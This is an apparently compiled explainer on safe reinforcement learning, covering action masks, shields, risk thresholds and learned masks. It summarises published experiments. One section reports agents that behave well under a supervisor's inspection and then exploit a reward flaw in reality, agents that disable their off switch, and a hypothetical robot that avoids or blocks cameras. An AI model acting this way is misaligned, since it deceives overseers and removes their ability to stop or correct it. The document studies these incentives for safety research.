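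Krasowski and colleagues distinguish between *safe states*, which meet the safety specification now, and *provably safe states*, which also have at least one verified action. The cart at speed 3 with 2 cells left is in a safe state because it has not crashed, but that state is not provably safe. The safe set in the cart example is the set of provably safe states.

The safety function can be 1 only if every state that might come next is also provably safe. The guarantee then follows by induction. A system that starts in a provably safe state has a verified action, which leads to another provably safe state with its own verified action, and so on until the episode ends. The final state only has to meet the specification, since the agent does not act again.

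A program can verify that an action is safe in two ways. It can calculate a set of provably safe states in advance and check that the action leads to one of them. Or it can predict whether the agent could take the action and then follow a known manoeuvre, such as full braking, to a state where it can stay safe. If the cart speeds up and then brakes, it covers 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells, one more than it has, so both methods mask speeding up.

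The guarantee depends on a model that includes every relevant outcome, though the model can otherwise be simpler than reality. Suppose the rails are slippery, so that a moving cart sometimes slides one extra cell. With 3 cells left at speed 2, the original mask lets the agent keep its speed. If the cart then slides, it uses up all 3 cells while still at speed 2 and will crash on its next move. A mask built for slippery rails would allow only slowing down. On dry rails, this mask would still be safe but would make the cart slower than necessary.

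The program also needs to know the current state to within a known margin of error. Krasowski and colleagues point out that an autonomous system is provably safe only if its designers have verified its perception. Other people's behaviour is especially hard to bound, so designers often settle for *legal safety*, which does not count unavoidable accidents that others cause as failures.

The agent must also always have at least one verified action. The induction ensures this if the starting state is provably safe and the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the mask may remove every action, so designers should specify a fallback, such as braking as hard as possible.

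Calculating safe sets can take a lot of computation. Krasowski and colleagues report that Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability analysis, which can handle safe sets of almost any shape, is infeasible for systems with more than four state variables. Masking is also harder than replacing unsafe choices, because it has to find a large enough share of the safe actions for the agent to learn from, while replacement can work with just one safe action.

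### Shields before and after the choice

A *shield* uses a safety specification and a model of the environment to block unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for building shields for learning agents. The designer writes the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the tank never runs dry". The designer also supplies an *abstraction*, a simplified model of what the environment can do.

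The paper's main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and, when the valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. The agent opens and closes the valve but has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield stops it from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres while the valve was closed.

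The program finds these limits by treating the task as a game against an environment that can make any move the abstraction permits. An action is safe if the agent can still avoid every violation afterwards, whatever the environment does. The shield blocks only the actions that fail this test, a property that Alshiekh and colleagues call *minimum interference*. But the interference is minimal only for that abstraction. If the real outflow never stopped, opening the valve at a slightly higher level might be safe, but the shield would still block it.

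The tank's shield must also track how long ago the valve last changed, so the same water level can have different masks at different times. This could break the rule that a mask should depend only on the state. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent observe the shield's internal state as well as the environment's. The environment and shield together form an ordinary MDP, so learning algorithms that converge on such MDPs also converge with a shield.

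The guarantee no longer holds if the environment does something the abstraction rules out. In the tank game, this counts as a win for the agent and leads to a state from which it can no longer lose. The shield would then allow every action, even though the model has just proved wrong. A practical system should raise an alarm instead. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer that adds a monitor to check whether observed behaviour still matches the model.

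Alshiekh and colleagues propose placing the shield either before or after the agent chooses. A *preemptive* shield is an action mask. A *post-posed* shield checks the agent's chosen action, as a permission system might check a language model's tool call, and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

A post-posed shield works with any agent, including one that has already finished training. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield runs the highest-ranked safe one. The drawback is that the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from an action that the shield blocked. The designer can penalise the action, which teaches the agent to avoid it without causing an accident but does not guarantee that the agent will stop choosing it. The designer can instead give the action the reward that its replacement earned, but then the agent has no reason to stop choosing it. The shield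 therefore has to stay in place after training with either option.

In the shielding experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. An unshielded agent learning to drive a simulated car around a block was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. An experiment in a 9×9 grid world also tested large penalties for unsafe actions as an alternative to a shield. The penalized agent did not reach the maximum reward, but the shielded agent and an unshielded agent without the large penalties both did.

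### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Masking, replacement and projection produce different behaviour even with the same safe set. Suppose the cart has 5 cells left at speed 2, and the unmasked policy assigns probability 0.05 to slowing down, 0.15 to keeping speed and 0.80 to speeding up. Each method redistributes the 0.80 differently.

| Method | Slow down | Keep speed |
|---|---|---|
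| Masking | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Replacement with braking | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Projection | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Masking preserves the policy's 3-to-1 preference for keeping speed. Random replacement makes the agent try the safe actions more evenly, which helps it explore but uses less of what it has learned. Projection chooses the closest safe change of speed, which is no change. If the agent tries to speed up twice in a row, projection keeps the speed at 2 both times and leaves the cart with 1 cell, so it can only brake. Krasowski and colleagues similarly found in their experiments that projecting to the edge of the safe actions often left few safe actions at the next step.

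The comparison used two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that could move in only two dimensions. It covered five learning algorithms with ten runs each, and every method used the same set of provably safe states. No agent with a safety method violated the specification. Without one, three of the five algorithms had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 on the quadrotor task after training.

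Random replacement earned the highest average reward across the five algorithms on the quadrotor task. Two of the algorithms, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and a discrete version of PPO, chose from a list of separate actions. The next table shows their average rewards on the task after training. Values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Discrete PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | about −0.25 | −0.15 |
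| Random replacement | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| Random replacement with a penalty | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Projection | −0.34 | −0.09 |
| Projection with a penalty | −0.24 | −0.05 |

On the quadrotor task, masking did worse than random replacement with both algorithms. The standard deviations for masking were 0.14 and 0.16, larger than its gaps to random replacement, so the ranking might change in another experiment. Krasowski and colleagues write that masking performs well with discrete actions, which better describes the pendulum results. There, masking earned −0.07 with both algorithms, while random replacement without a penalty earned −0.09 and −0.07.

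The average over all five algorithms is also not a fair test of masking in general. Krasowski and colleagues knew of no way to mask continuous actions, so they designed a simple one that rescales the agent's choice to fit a smaller range. The smaller range must have the same centre as the full one, so it can leave out many safe actions. Even so, masking had the best quadrotor result among the methods tested with TD3, a continuous algorithm.

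On the quadrotor task, penalising the agent each time the safety check changed its choice improved the average results of both replacement and projection. It also made the agents rely less on the check. With discrete PPO and projection, the check intervened on 2% of steps, down from 46%. A masked agent never chooses an unsafe action, so this penalty would never apply to it, but a designer could penalise it for entering states where the mask leaves few actions.

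Alshiekh and colleagues tested agents in a 15×9 grid world, and the only one to find the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield overruled it. Designers would therefore have to test whether such a penalty helps in their task.

With replacement or projection, the designer must also decide which action the update should credit. PPO assumes that the actions in its training data came from its own policy. When Krasowski and colleagues credited the replacement instead of the agent's own choice, the reward of discrete PPO with random replacement fell from −0.13 to −0.42. A discrete mask avoids this problem because the action the agent chooses is always the one that runs.

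The benchmark generally supports replacement as a simple default, especially when the designer already has a reliable safe controller. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a suitable mathematical formulation of the safety limits already exists, because small numerical errors can prevent the program from finding a closest safe action. Their tasks had only two and six state variables, so the methods could rank differently on more complex systems.

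### Allowing a small risk

If every action carries some risk, a mask that allows only completely safe actions will allow none. A robot on an icy path, for example, may have a small chance of slipping whatever it does. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a toolkit that lets designers set a limit on risk instead. It consists of TempestPy, a Python library for building shields, and MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with hazards such as slippery tiles and hostile agents.

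The toolkit calculates the risk of each action in each state:

risk(s,a) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · p(s′)

Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and p(s′) is the probability of a later violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. The mask allows every action whose risk is at or below a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it allows those with the lowest risk, so the agent always has an action available but can sometimes take one whose risk exceeds δ.

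Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid world where the agent had to cross slippery tiles near lava. The agent slipped in the direction a tile tilted with probability 0.1. On a tile that tilts towards neighbouring lava, the risk is therefore at least ten times the higher threshold, so the shields kept the agent further from the lava. Agents with either threshold earned a high reward early in training and had few violations. Agents without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

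In another grid world, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. Pranger and Könighofer used a threshold of 0 and calculated the risk by assuming the adversary would always make the most dangerous move. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one kept getting caught and its reward stayed low. The unshielded agent's penalty for being caught was 1, the same size as the reward for reaching the goal, so the experiment does not show whether a larger penalty would have worked better.

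The threshold limits the risk of each action, not of a whole episode. Suppose each step along a cliff path has a 1% chance of a fall, and the agent can leave the path safely after any step. The calculated risk of each step is then 1%, because the calculation assumes that the agent will leave the path right afterwards. A 1% threshold therefore allows every step, and over 100 steps the chance of a fall is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If both the chance per step and the threshold were 0.1%, it would still be about 10%. A designer who wants to limit the risk of an entire episode has to allow for its length or track how much risk the agent has already taken.

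The toolkit also still needs a model. It generates one automatically for MiniGridSafe worlds, but for other environments the designer has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. An error in either could make the calculated risks wrong. The current version lists every state, which restricts it to small state spaces.

### Hard masks or costs in the objective

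The alternative to blocking unsafe actions is to let the agent take them but count the harm as a cost. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward. *Constrained reinforcement learning* instead looks for the policy with the highest expected return J among those whose expected cost C stays below a limit c. A common method is to maximise

J − λ(C − c)

and to raise the weight λ for as long as the cost is above the limit. This saves the designer from having to guess the right size of penalty in advance.

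The main argument for a hard mask is that it prevents accidents from the first step of training. An agent that learns from costs usually has to experience some violations before it can avoid them, which is unacceptable if it controls a real car. Even after training, a limit on the average cost permits occasional accidents. For instance, a limit of 0.01 crashes per trip allows one crash in every 100 trips.

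Penalizing unsafe actions by a fixed amount, instead of masking them, lets the agent trade safety for reward. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 extra point but has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash. With a crash penalty of 100, the expected loss is 0.1 points, so the agent takes the shortcut. The penalty would have to exceed 1,000 to deter it, and a different shortcut might need a larger one. A mask that allows no risk of a crash would remove the shortcut however many points it earned.

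Penalizing unsafe actions, unlike masking them, does not require a model. Krasowski and colleagues see considerable potential for penalties where unsafe actions do no major damage, because the agent can learn about danger from experience. A mask is only as reliable as its model, and building an accurate model may be harder than solving the task. Agents that explore unsafe actions may also learn more about how the environment works.

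Masks can also be too cautious. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stays at the side of the road forever because its safety function approves no other action. The designer trades off safety against performance when choosing the specification and the margins in the model, although Krasowski and colleagues write that provably safe methods involve no such trade-off because safety always comes first. A mask that assumes slippery rails makes the cart safer if the rails might be wet, but slows it down if they are dry.

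The experiments do not show which approach earns more reward. Krasowski and colleagues compared their safety methods with ordinary rather than constrained reinforcement learning. Alshiekh and colleagues tested large penalties in one grid world, and Pranger and Könighofer used a single penalty size in each of their grid worlds. A well-tuned constraint might have done better than these penalties.

Designers can combine the two methods by training an agent with penalties for unsafe actions in a simulator, where crashes do no physical damage, and adding a post-posed shield before the agent controls a real machine. If training goes well, the agent will rarely need the shield. The shield can block the unsafe choices that remain, provided that its model covers the real machine.

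## What does an agent learn about actions it was never allowed to take?

An agent learns almost nothing about actions that a mask always removes. It never sees where they lead or what reward they bring, and their logits get zero gradient. Training therefore doesn't teach the agent to avoid these actions, so it may choose them once the mask is gone, even if it performs well with the mask in place.

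This matters mainly for unsafe and forbidden actions, because the environment will carry them out if the mask fails or someone removes it.

### What training leaves behind

Consider again the cart that is 5 cells from a wall and moving at speed 2. Suppose it loses 1 point per move until it reaches the wall, and 100 more if it crashes. A Q-learning program starts every Q-value at 0 and masks speeding up, which would make a crash unavoidable. With no discounting, the agent learns that keeping its speed is worth −3 and slowing down is worth −4, because reaching the wall takes three moves in the first case and four in the second. Speeding up is worth less than −100, but its Q-value stays at 0 because the agent never tries it. If someone removes the mask, an agent that picks the highest Q-value will speed up.

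A policy network can also go wrong because it uses the same weights to produce the logits in every state. Far from the wall, speeding up is allowed and saves time, so training raises its logit. Near the wall, the mask prevents training from lowering that logit, so the high value may carry over. This would be the reverse of what Zabounidis and colleagues call valid action suppression, where training without a mask lowers an action's logit in states where the agent needs it.

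In an extreme case, a training run reported by Kristensen and Burelli failed after about 1.5 million steps because the unmasked policy put all its probability on an invalid move, leaving none on valid moves for the program to scale up. The agent had earned high rewards until then, so good results under a mask can hide a useless unmasked policy. Huang and Ontañón's µRTS agents kept more of their skill without the mask, though on the largest map they went back to selecting empty positions in most steps.

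### Removing a shield after training

The most direct evidence on unsafe actions comes from Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with deep Q-learning to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash. At each crossing, the shield calculates the risk of a collision in each corridor over the next few steps and applies a risk threshold as described earlier.

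The experiment compared four kinds of training, each lasting 270,000 steps:

- no shield
- a strict shield, which blocked any corridor with a collision risk above 1%
- a strict *informed* shield, which also gave the agent a reward of −100 for each corridor it blocked
- a permissive informed shield, which blocked only corridors with a risk above 50%

An informed shield updates the agent's estimates for the blocked actions even though the agent never takes them. An ordinary shield gives no such feedback, so it works like the masks described so far.

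One set of agents earned 100 points for winning, lost 100 for losing and got only 10 for an apple. These rewards encouraged them to play recklessly and cut off the other snake. The table shows how the trained agents did in 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 games with the strict shield.

| Training | Wins without shield | Average reward without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward with shield |
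|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.1 | 913 | 96.0 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 39.1 | 906 | 93.3 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 60.3 | 919 | 97.5 |
| Permissive informed shield | 741 | 45.1 | 925 | 96.9 |

During training, all the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one, but the order reversed when the shield was removed. The agent trained with the strict shield and no feedback won 208 fewer games without the shield than with it, while the agent trained without a shield won only 43 fewer. Könighofer and colleagues also paused training every 10,000 steps to play 1,000 games without a shield, and the agents being trained without one had fewer collisions in these tests too.

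The strict informed shield closed a little over half of the reward gap and a little under half of the win gap. The permissive one closed much less, probably because it blocked fewer corridors and so gave less feedback. For a second set of agents, whose rewards favoured collecting apples over attacking, feedback from the strict shield also reduced collisions considerably, but feedback from the permissive shield did not.

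Könighofer and colleagues suggest that informed shields fall short because they penalise actions that *could* lead to a collision several moves later, which may make it harder for the agent to identify the danger. The size of the penalty may also contribute. The agent loses 100 points for choosing a corridor with a 2% risk, the same as for one that leads to an almost certain crash. An agent that never enters a risky corridor also has no chance to learn how to get out of one, so a single mistake without the shield puts it in an unfamiliar position.

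These results come from one game and one learning algorithm. Playing 1,000 games averages out luck in play, but not luck in training. Luck in play could explain the small differences among the four results with the shield, but the difference between 698 and 870 wins is too large for that.

### Removing a shield gradually

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) compared removing a shield suddenly with fading it out. The six grid worlds included a maze with traps and a rover that could run out of fuel. The agents saw only part of the state, such as nearby cells. The shield tracked every state the agent might be in and allowed an action only if it was safe in all of them. The program applied the shield through the masking function of a standard software library, so the experiment tested an action mask directly.

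The main results are for agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that uses raw returns. Some had a shield throughout and some had none. Others had a shield for the first 1,000 episodes, then either lost it at once or had it applied with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The next table gives the average number of violations across the six tasks, with at most one per episode.

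| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

Fading the shield out gradually works because the agent occasionally takes an action the shield would have blocked and receives the negative reward for it. The shield still prevents most accidents, so the agent continues to see successful episodes. If the shield is switched off suddenly, the agent has to learn about all the unsafe actions at once. Carr and colleagues write that the agent then remembers some good decisions but relies too much on the shield.

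Fading out the shield led to an average of 27 violations during learning, compared with none when the shield stayed on. It is unclear from the paper how many episodes the fade took, so the count may be low partly because the shield was still partly active in some episodes. The agents still violated the specification occasionally after learning, so they had not completely learned to avoid unsafe actions.

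In the Snake experiment, agents that lost their shield did worse than agents that had never had one. Carr and colleagues found the opposite, even when they removed the shield suddenly. Their agents that lost the shield committed 502 violations after learning, compared with 1,023 for agents that never had one. One likely reason is that their agents kept training for 4,000 episodes after the shield was switched off, while Könighofer and colleagues tested theirs without further training. The agents that never had a shield were also weaker in Carr and colleagues' tasks, where rewards were rare and some of these agents never found a good policy. Starting with a shield gave the other agents experience of reaching the goal.

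### A model of modified actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) develops a theory of how learning algorithms respond when something changes their actions. Its *modified-action Markov decision process* is an ordinary MDP with an added function, P_A(a|π,s), that gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can represent a mask, a person who overrides the agent, or a damaged motor.

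To represent a constraint, the function takes this form:

P_A(a|π,s) = π(a|s) / Z(s) if a is allowed in s, and 0 otherwise

Here Z(s) is the valid mass, so P_A is the masked policy π′. Langlois and Everitt call the unmasked policy π the *virtual* policy and π′, the policy that runs, the *empirical* policy.

In an ordinary MDP, several different learning objectives lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that these objectives can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions. Two of the objectives are versions of Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates a Q-value using the next action from a policy instead of the best next action. One version takes that next action from π, and the other takes it from π′.

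| Objective | How it values the next state | Example | Response to a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | By the total reward the agent actually earns | Evolution strategies | Takes it into account |
| Bellman optimality | By the best action on the full list | Q-learning | Ignores it |
| Virtual policy value | By an action drawn from π | Virtual Sarsa | Ignores it |
| Empirical policy value | By an action drawn from π′ | Empirical Sarsa | Takes it into account for later steps but not the current one |

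Evolution strategies try out many variations of a policy and keep those that earn the most, without using any knowledge of states or actions.

For example, suppose a robot has to choose between two corridors. In the main corridor, walking earns 4 and running would earn 10, but a constraint rules out running. In the service corridor, the robot may run and earns 6. With reward maximisation, it takes the service corridor. With Bellman optimality or virtual policy value, it values the main corridor at 10, goes there and earns only 4 because it has to walk. With empirical policy value, it values the main corridor at 4, the reward for walking, so it chooses the service corridor. But if it does end up in the main corridor, it still tries to run, because it compares the actions available now as if each would be carried out.

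Ignoring a constraint therefore reduces reward. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a later paper on the causal structure of agents, likewise notes that ignoring how one's decisions might be overridden is generally suboptimal. Langlois and Everitt argue that an agent that ignores a constraint can still be useful to designers, because it has no incentive to get around the constraint.

They distinguish two such incentives. An agent with an *adversarial state incentive* prefers to reach states where the constraint is looser, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling its off switch. An agent with an *adversarial policy incentive* changes its policy to avoid a modification in the current step, for example by choosing actions that don't trigger the constraint or by appearing harmless when someone inspects the policy. "Adversarial" describes the effect and doesn't imply that the agent intends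 to deceive anyone. Reward maximisation creates both incentives, empirical policy value creates only the first, and the other two objectives create neither.

### What the agents did in experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a task where the agent first chooses between a simulation and reality. In 10% of episodes, it ends up in the one it did not choose. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent loses 3.

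The agents learned the same policy in all 100 training runs of each algorithm. The last column of the table gives the expected return, calculated from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
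| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Choosing reality and completing the task in both places would have earned 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignored the supervisor and kept getting caught. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by choosing the simulation. The evolution strategy found a policy that passed the check and then, in reality, exploited the flaw in the reward. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of *treacherous turn*, in which an agent behaves well only until it has more freedom. They consider the first two agents arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because repeated failures make the flaw obvious.

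Two other tasks showed that ignoring modifications can be safe or harmful. In one, the agent might be stopped permanently on its way to a goal unless it first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which the program replaced 90% of its actions with random ones. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they ignore damage to their own ability to act, just as they ignore interruptions by a supervisor. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it.

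### Do these results apply to action masks?

Langlois and Everitt do not work out what each algorithm does under a strict mask, so the conclusions here are inferences from their definitions, except where another source supports them.

A correctly masked policy gradient follows the reward-maximisation objective, since it raises the return of π′. It can therefore create a state incentive, so the agent may favour states where the mask is looser if they lead to a higher return. The delivery van described earlier does this, as its designers want, when it returns to the depot, because reloading makes customer B available again.

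The same incentive causes problems when a mask enforces a rule in only some of the places where it should apply. Suppose a mask limits a warehouse robot's speed only in aisles with a camera. If speed earns reward, the robot may learn to use aisles without cameras, or to block a camera if it can. Masking high speeds in every aisle would remove the advantage of avoiding or blocking cameras. Designers should therefore check which actions can loosen the mask later, as well as which ones do harm directly.

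Recent work on robots supports the idea that agents adapt to restrictions during training. It uses *safety filters*, shields that act after the agent chooses an action and usually change an unsafe action to a nearby safe one. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy maximises its return with the filter in place and adapts to the filter's interventions, even though its reward contains no safety term. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. These adaptations are helpful, but they arise in the same way as the warehouse robot's detours.

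A mask that depends only on the state should not create a policy incentive, because the agent can't change the current mask by changing its policy. This doesn't hold if a program builds the restriction from the agent's outputs. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, in a task with three actions where the program favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. It earned −0.54, the lowest of five algorithms, while the evolution strategy earned 0.55. They say that REINFORCE behaves differently from the other algorithms and leave a precise description to future work. This doesn't contradict the inference about masked policy gradients, because ordinary REINFORCE computes its gradient from π even when the actions come from a modified policy, the same mismatch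 as in naive masking.

The claim that Q-learning ignores constraints depends on an assumption. Langlois and Everitt prove that its Q-values converge to those of the unconstrained task if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An agent that is interrupted only half the time can still meet this condition, but an agent with a strict mask can't, because it never takes a masked action.

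In the two-corridor example, the Q-value of running in the main corridor would stay at its starting value. If the program takes the maximum over all actions, whether the agent "ignores" the mask depends on that starting value, which the programmer chooses before training. If every Q-value starts at 0, the main corridor is valued at 4, the value of walking, and the robot chooses the service corridor. If every Q-value starts at 20, the main corridor is valued at 20, and the robot goes there but earns only 4.

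The correct version of masked Q-learning takes the maximum over only the allowed actions. It learns the values of the constrained task, so the robot chooses the service corridor regardless of the starting values. This version has the same state incentive as a masked policy gradient. A designer who wants an agent to disregard a restriction therefore can't rely on Q-learning alone. The designer has to let the agent try the restricted actions somewhere, such as in a simulator.

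### Keeping the mask in place

The simplest remedy is to use the mask whenever the agent acts. In the Snake experiment, every agent won more than 900 of 1,000 games with the strict shield and never lost by colliding. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) presents a proof that, with enough training, an agent that keeps its filter can perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. *FAITH* states a similar result for a perfect filter. A filter that also blocks useful safe actions can still lower the best return the agent can achieve.

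Agents usually do better when the restriction is in place from the start of training. A shield added only at deployment can force the agent into safe but inefficient behaviour, as *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), a small drone's PPO controller trained without a filter followed its path poorly once the filter started correcting it, while one trained with the filter flew more smoothly. Controllers can also *chatter*, repeatedly trying to cross a limit and being pushed back. The size of the problem depends on the task, since the Snake agent that trained without a shield adapted much better, winning 913 games when it got one.

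Keeping the mask has two main drawbacks. The mask must be computed at every decision. In Snake, looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. Safety also depends entirely on the mask, since the agent has not learned to avoid the actions the mask blocks. If the mask fails, the agent may behave worse than one that trained without it.

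### Penalising attempts as well

As described earlier, a designer can penalise the agent whenever a post-posed shield changes its choice. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had the best results with a penalty that grew with the size of the correction:

adjusted reward = reward − α (size of correction)²

If the agent requests a thrust of 0.9 and the filter reduces it to 0.6, the squared correction is 0.09, and the weight α scales this penalty. In theory, the best policy never proposes an action that needs correcting, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that in practice the result depends on α and the trained policy is not guaranteed to always be safe.

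In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train a humanoid robot to work without a filter. They defined a *barrier function*, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. During training in simulation, the filter limited how fast the barrier function could fall, so the robot had to approach danger more slowly as it got closer. The reward also favored actions that needed no correction. The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. Removing the filter saves computing power, which is scarce on a humanoid robot, but it also removes the filter's guarantee.

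These two studies used continuous actions. With a strict mask over a list of actions, the agent never attempts a masked action, so it has to learn about those actions in some other way. An informed shield updates the Q-value of every blocked action directly. For a policy network, the designer can add a loss term proportional to 1 − Z, which the job-shop study proposed for invalid actions and which would work the same way for unsafe ones.

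The cart's unmasked policy from the previous section has probabilities of 0.05 for slowing down, 0.15 for keeping speed and 0.80 for speeding up. With a weight of 1, the extra loss lowers the logit of speeding up by 0.16 and raises the other two by 0.04 and 0.12, before multiplying by the step size. The agent thus learns to favor speeding up less without ever doing it near the wall. But the loss also strengthens its existing preference for keeping speed over slowing down, as naive masking does when returns are positive. A smaller weight limits this side effect but also reduces how much the agent learns about speeding up.

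Like other penalties, this loss can suppress speeding up even on an open track, where it is safe. Informed shields closed only about half of the gap in Snake, so designers should test the agent without its mask in a simulator before relying on what it has learned.

### Fading the mask

Gradually removing the mask lets the agent try the actions it blocked and learn from the results. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests using a shield early in training and lifting it gradually as the agent's policy becomes safe. Results from Carr and colleagues support this, although Carr and colleagues recommend it mainly for shields that are too cautious and tasks where a violation is unfortunate but not critical.

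The drawback is that the agent has to take some unsafe actions to learn from them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same trade-off for shields that improve with new data, because collecting that data can mean exploring beyond what the shield allows. Even one violation may be unacceptable for a real car or drone, so designers would have to fade the mask in a simulator. The agent's knowledge of unsafe actions would then be only as accurate as the simulator's model of accidents.

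## Can a mask be learned when no rule supplies it?

An agent can learn a mask if it gets feedback on which actions were valid, either after trying them or through labels in a simulator. However, learned masks contain errors, and trial and error is poorly suited to unsafe actions because the agent causes an accident each time it tries one.

A mask may be missing because checking whether an action is valid takes too much computation. Reboul and colleagues give the example of civil engineering, where each action refines a building's design and only extensive simulation can show whether the new design meets the constraints. In other cases, the rules are available during training but not after deployment. A simulator can compute exactly which actions are valid, while a physical robot has only its sensor readings. A designer may also know the rules but be unable to apply them. For example, a program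 can't apply the rule "never repeat a digit in a row" to a photograph of a puzzle if it can't recognize the digits.

### Two kinds of mistake

A learned mask can allow an invalid action or remove a good one. If it allows an invalid action, the agent usually wastes a step, and the failure gives the program a new example to learn from. If it removes a good action, the agent never tries it, so the program gets no evidence that the action would have worked, and the mask can stay wrong however long the agent trains. This does no harm if the agent had no use for the action, but the agent can fail the whole task if the mask removes "descend" while the agent is standing on the only staircase.

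High accuracy can hide such mistakes. In Craftax, where few actions are valid in a typical state, a predictor that labeled every action invalid would be right more than 80% of the time but leave the agent with no actions to choose from. Even a predictor with 99% accuracy would misjudge at least one action in about 35% of states if its errors were independent.

### Learning from a game's refusals

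In *Learn What Not to Learn* (2018), Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues presented an early method for learning a mask with a neural network. They trained agents to play *Zork*, a text adventure from the late 1970s in which the player types commands such as "open mailbox". The game refuses impossible commands with a message only after the player has typed them, but a program can learn to predict these refusals. They are easier to learn than the value of a command, because the message appears at once, while a useful command may not earn points until much later.

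Their agent has one network for Q-values and another, the *action elimination network*, that predicts from the game's text whether it would refuse each command. The program removes a command only if

predicted refusal − margin of uncertainty > ℓ

The margin shrinks as the agent tries the command in similar situations. In the experiments, the threshold ℓ was 0.6. If the prediction were 0.9 and the margin 0.4, the command would stay available because the difference, 0.5, is below the threshold. If more refusals reduced the margin to 0.2, the difference would rise to 0.7 and the program would remove the command.

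This rule keeps an action available when its validity is uncertain, because an agent that can no longer try an action cannot learn that removing it was a mistake. Zahavy and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program never removes a valid action and the agent tries each invalid one only a limited number of times. The proof assumes that the expected refusal signal is a weighted sum of fixed features. In the experiments, the features came from a network that was still learning, so the guarantee held only approximately.

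On one quest with 215 commands, the agent did about as well as an agent with a hand-made list of 35. In the full game, which was harder, its best score averaged 44 out of 350 points after 2 million steps with 131 commands taken from a tutorial for solving it, and 16 with 1,227 commands. Both results beat earlier agents, but learning which commands to eliminate did not make up for the lack of a short list from someone who knew the solution. *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction* (2019) later reported a comparable score on the short list in about half the training steps, using a different agent design.

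*I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019) uses feedback about forbidden actions to change the Q-values instead of removing actions from the list. A wrongly penalised action stays available, so random exploration can still reveal the mistake.

### Mask learning as an exploration problem

If the agent has to try actions to find out which are valid, it should choose its attempts carefully. Reboul and colleagues study this choice in a setting where every state-action pair has a validity score:

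score(s,a) = φ(s,a) · u*

The agent knows the features φ(s,a), a list of d numbers, but not the weights u*. An action is valid if its score is positive. Trying any action reveals its exact score, but trying an invalid one also ends all reward for the episode.

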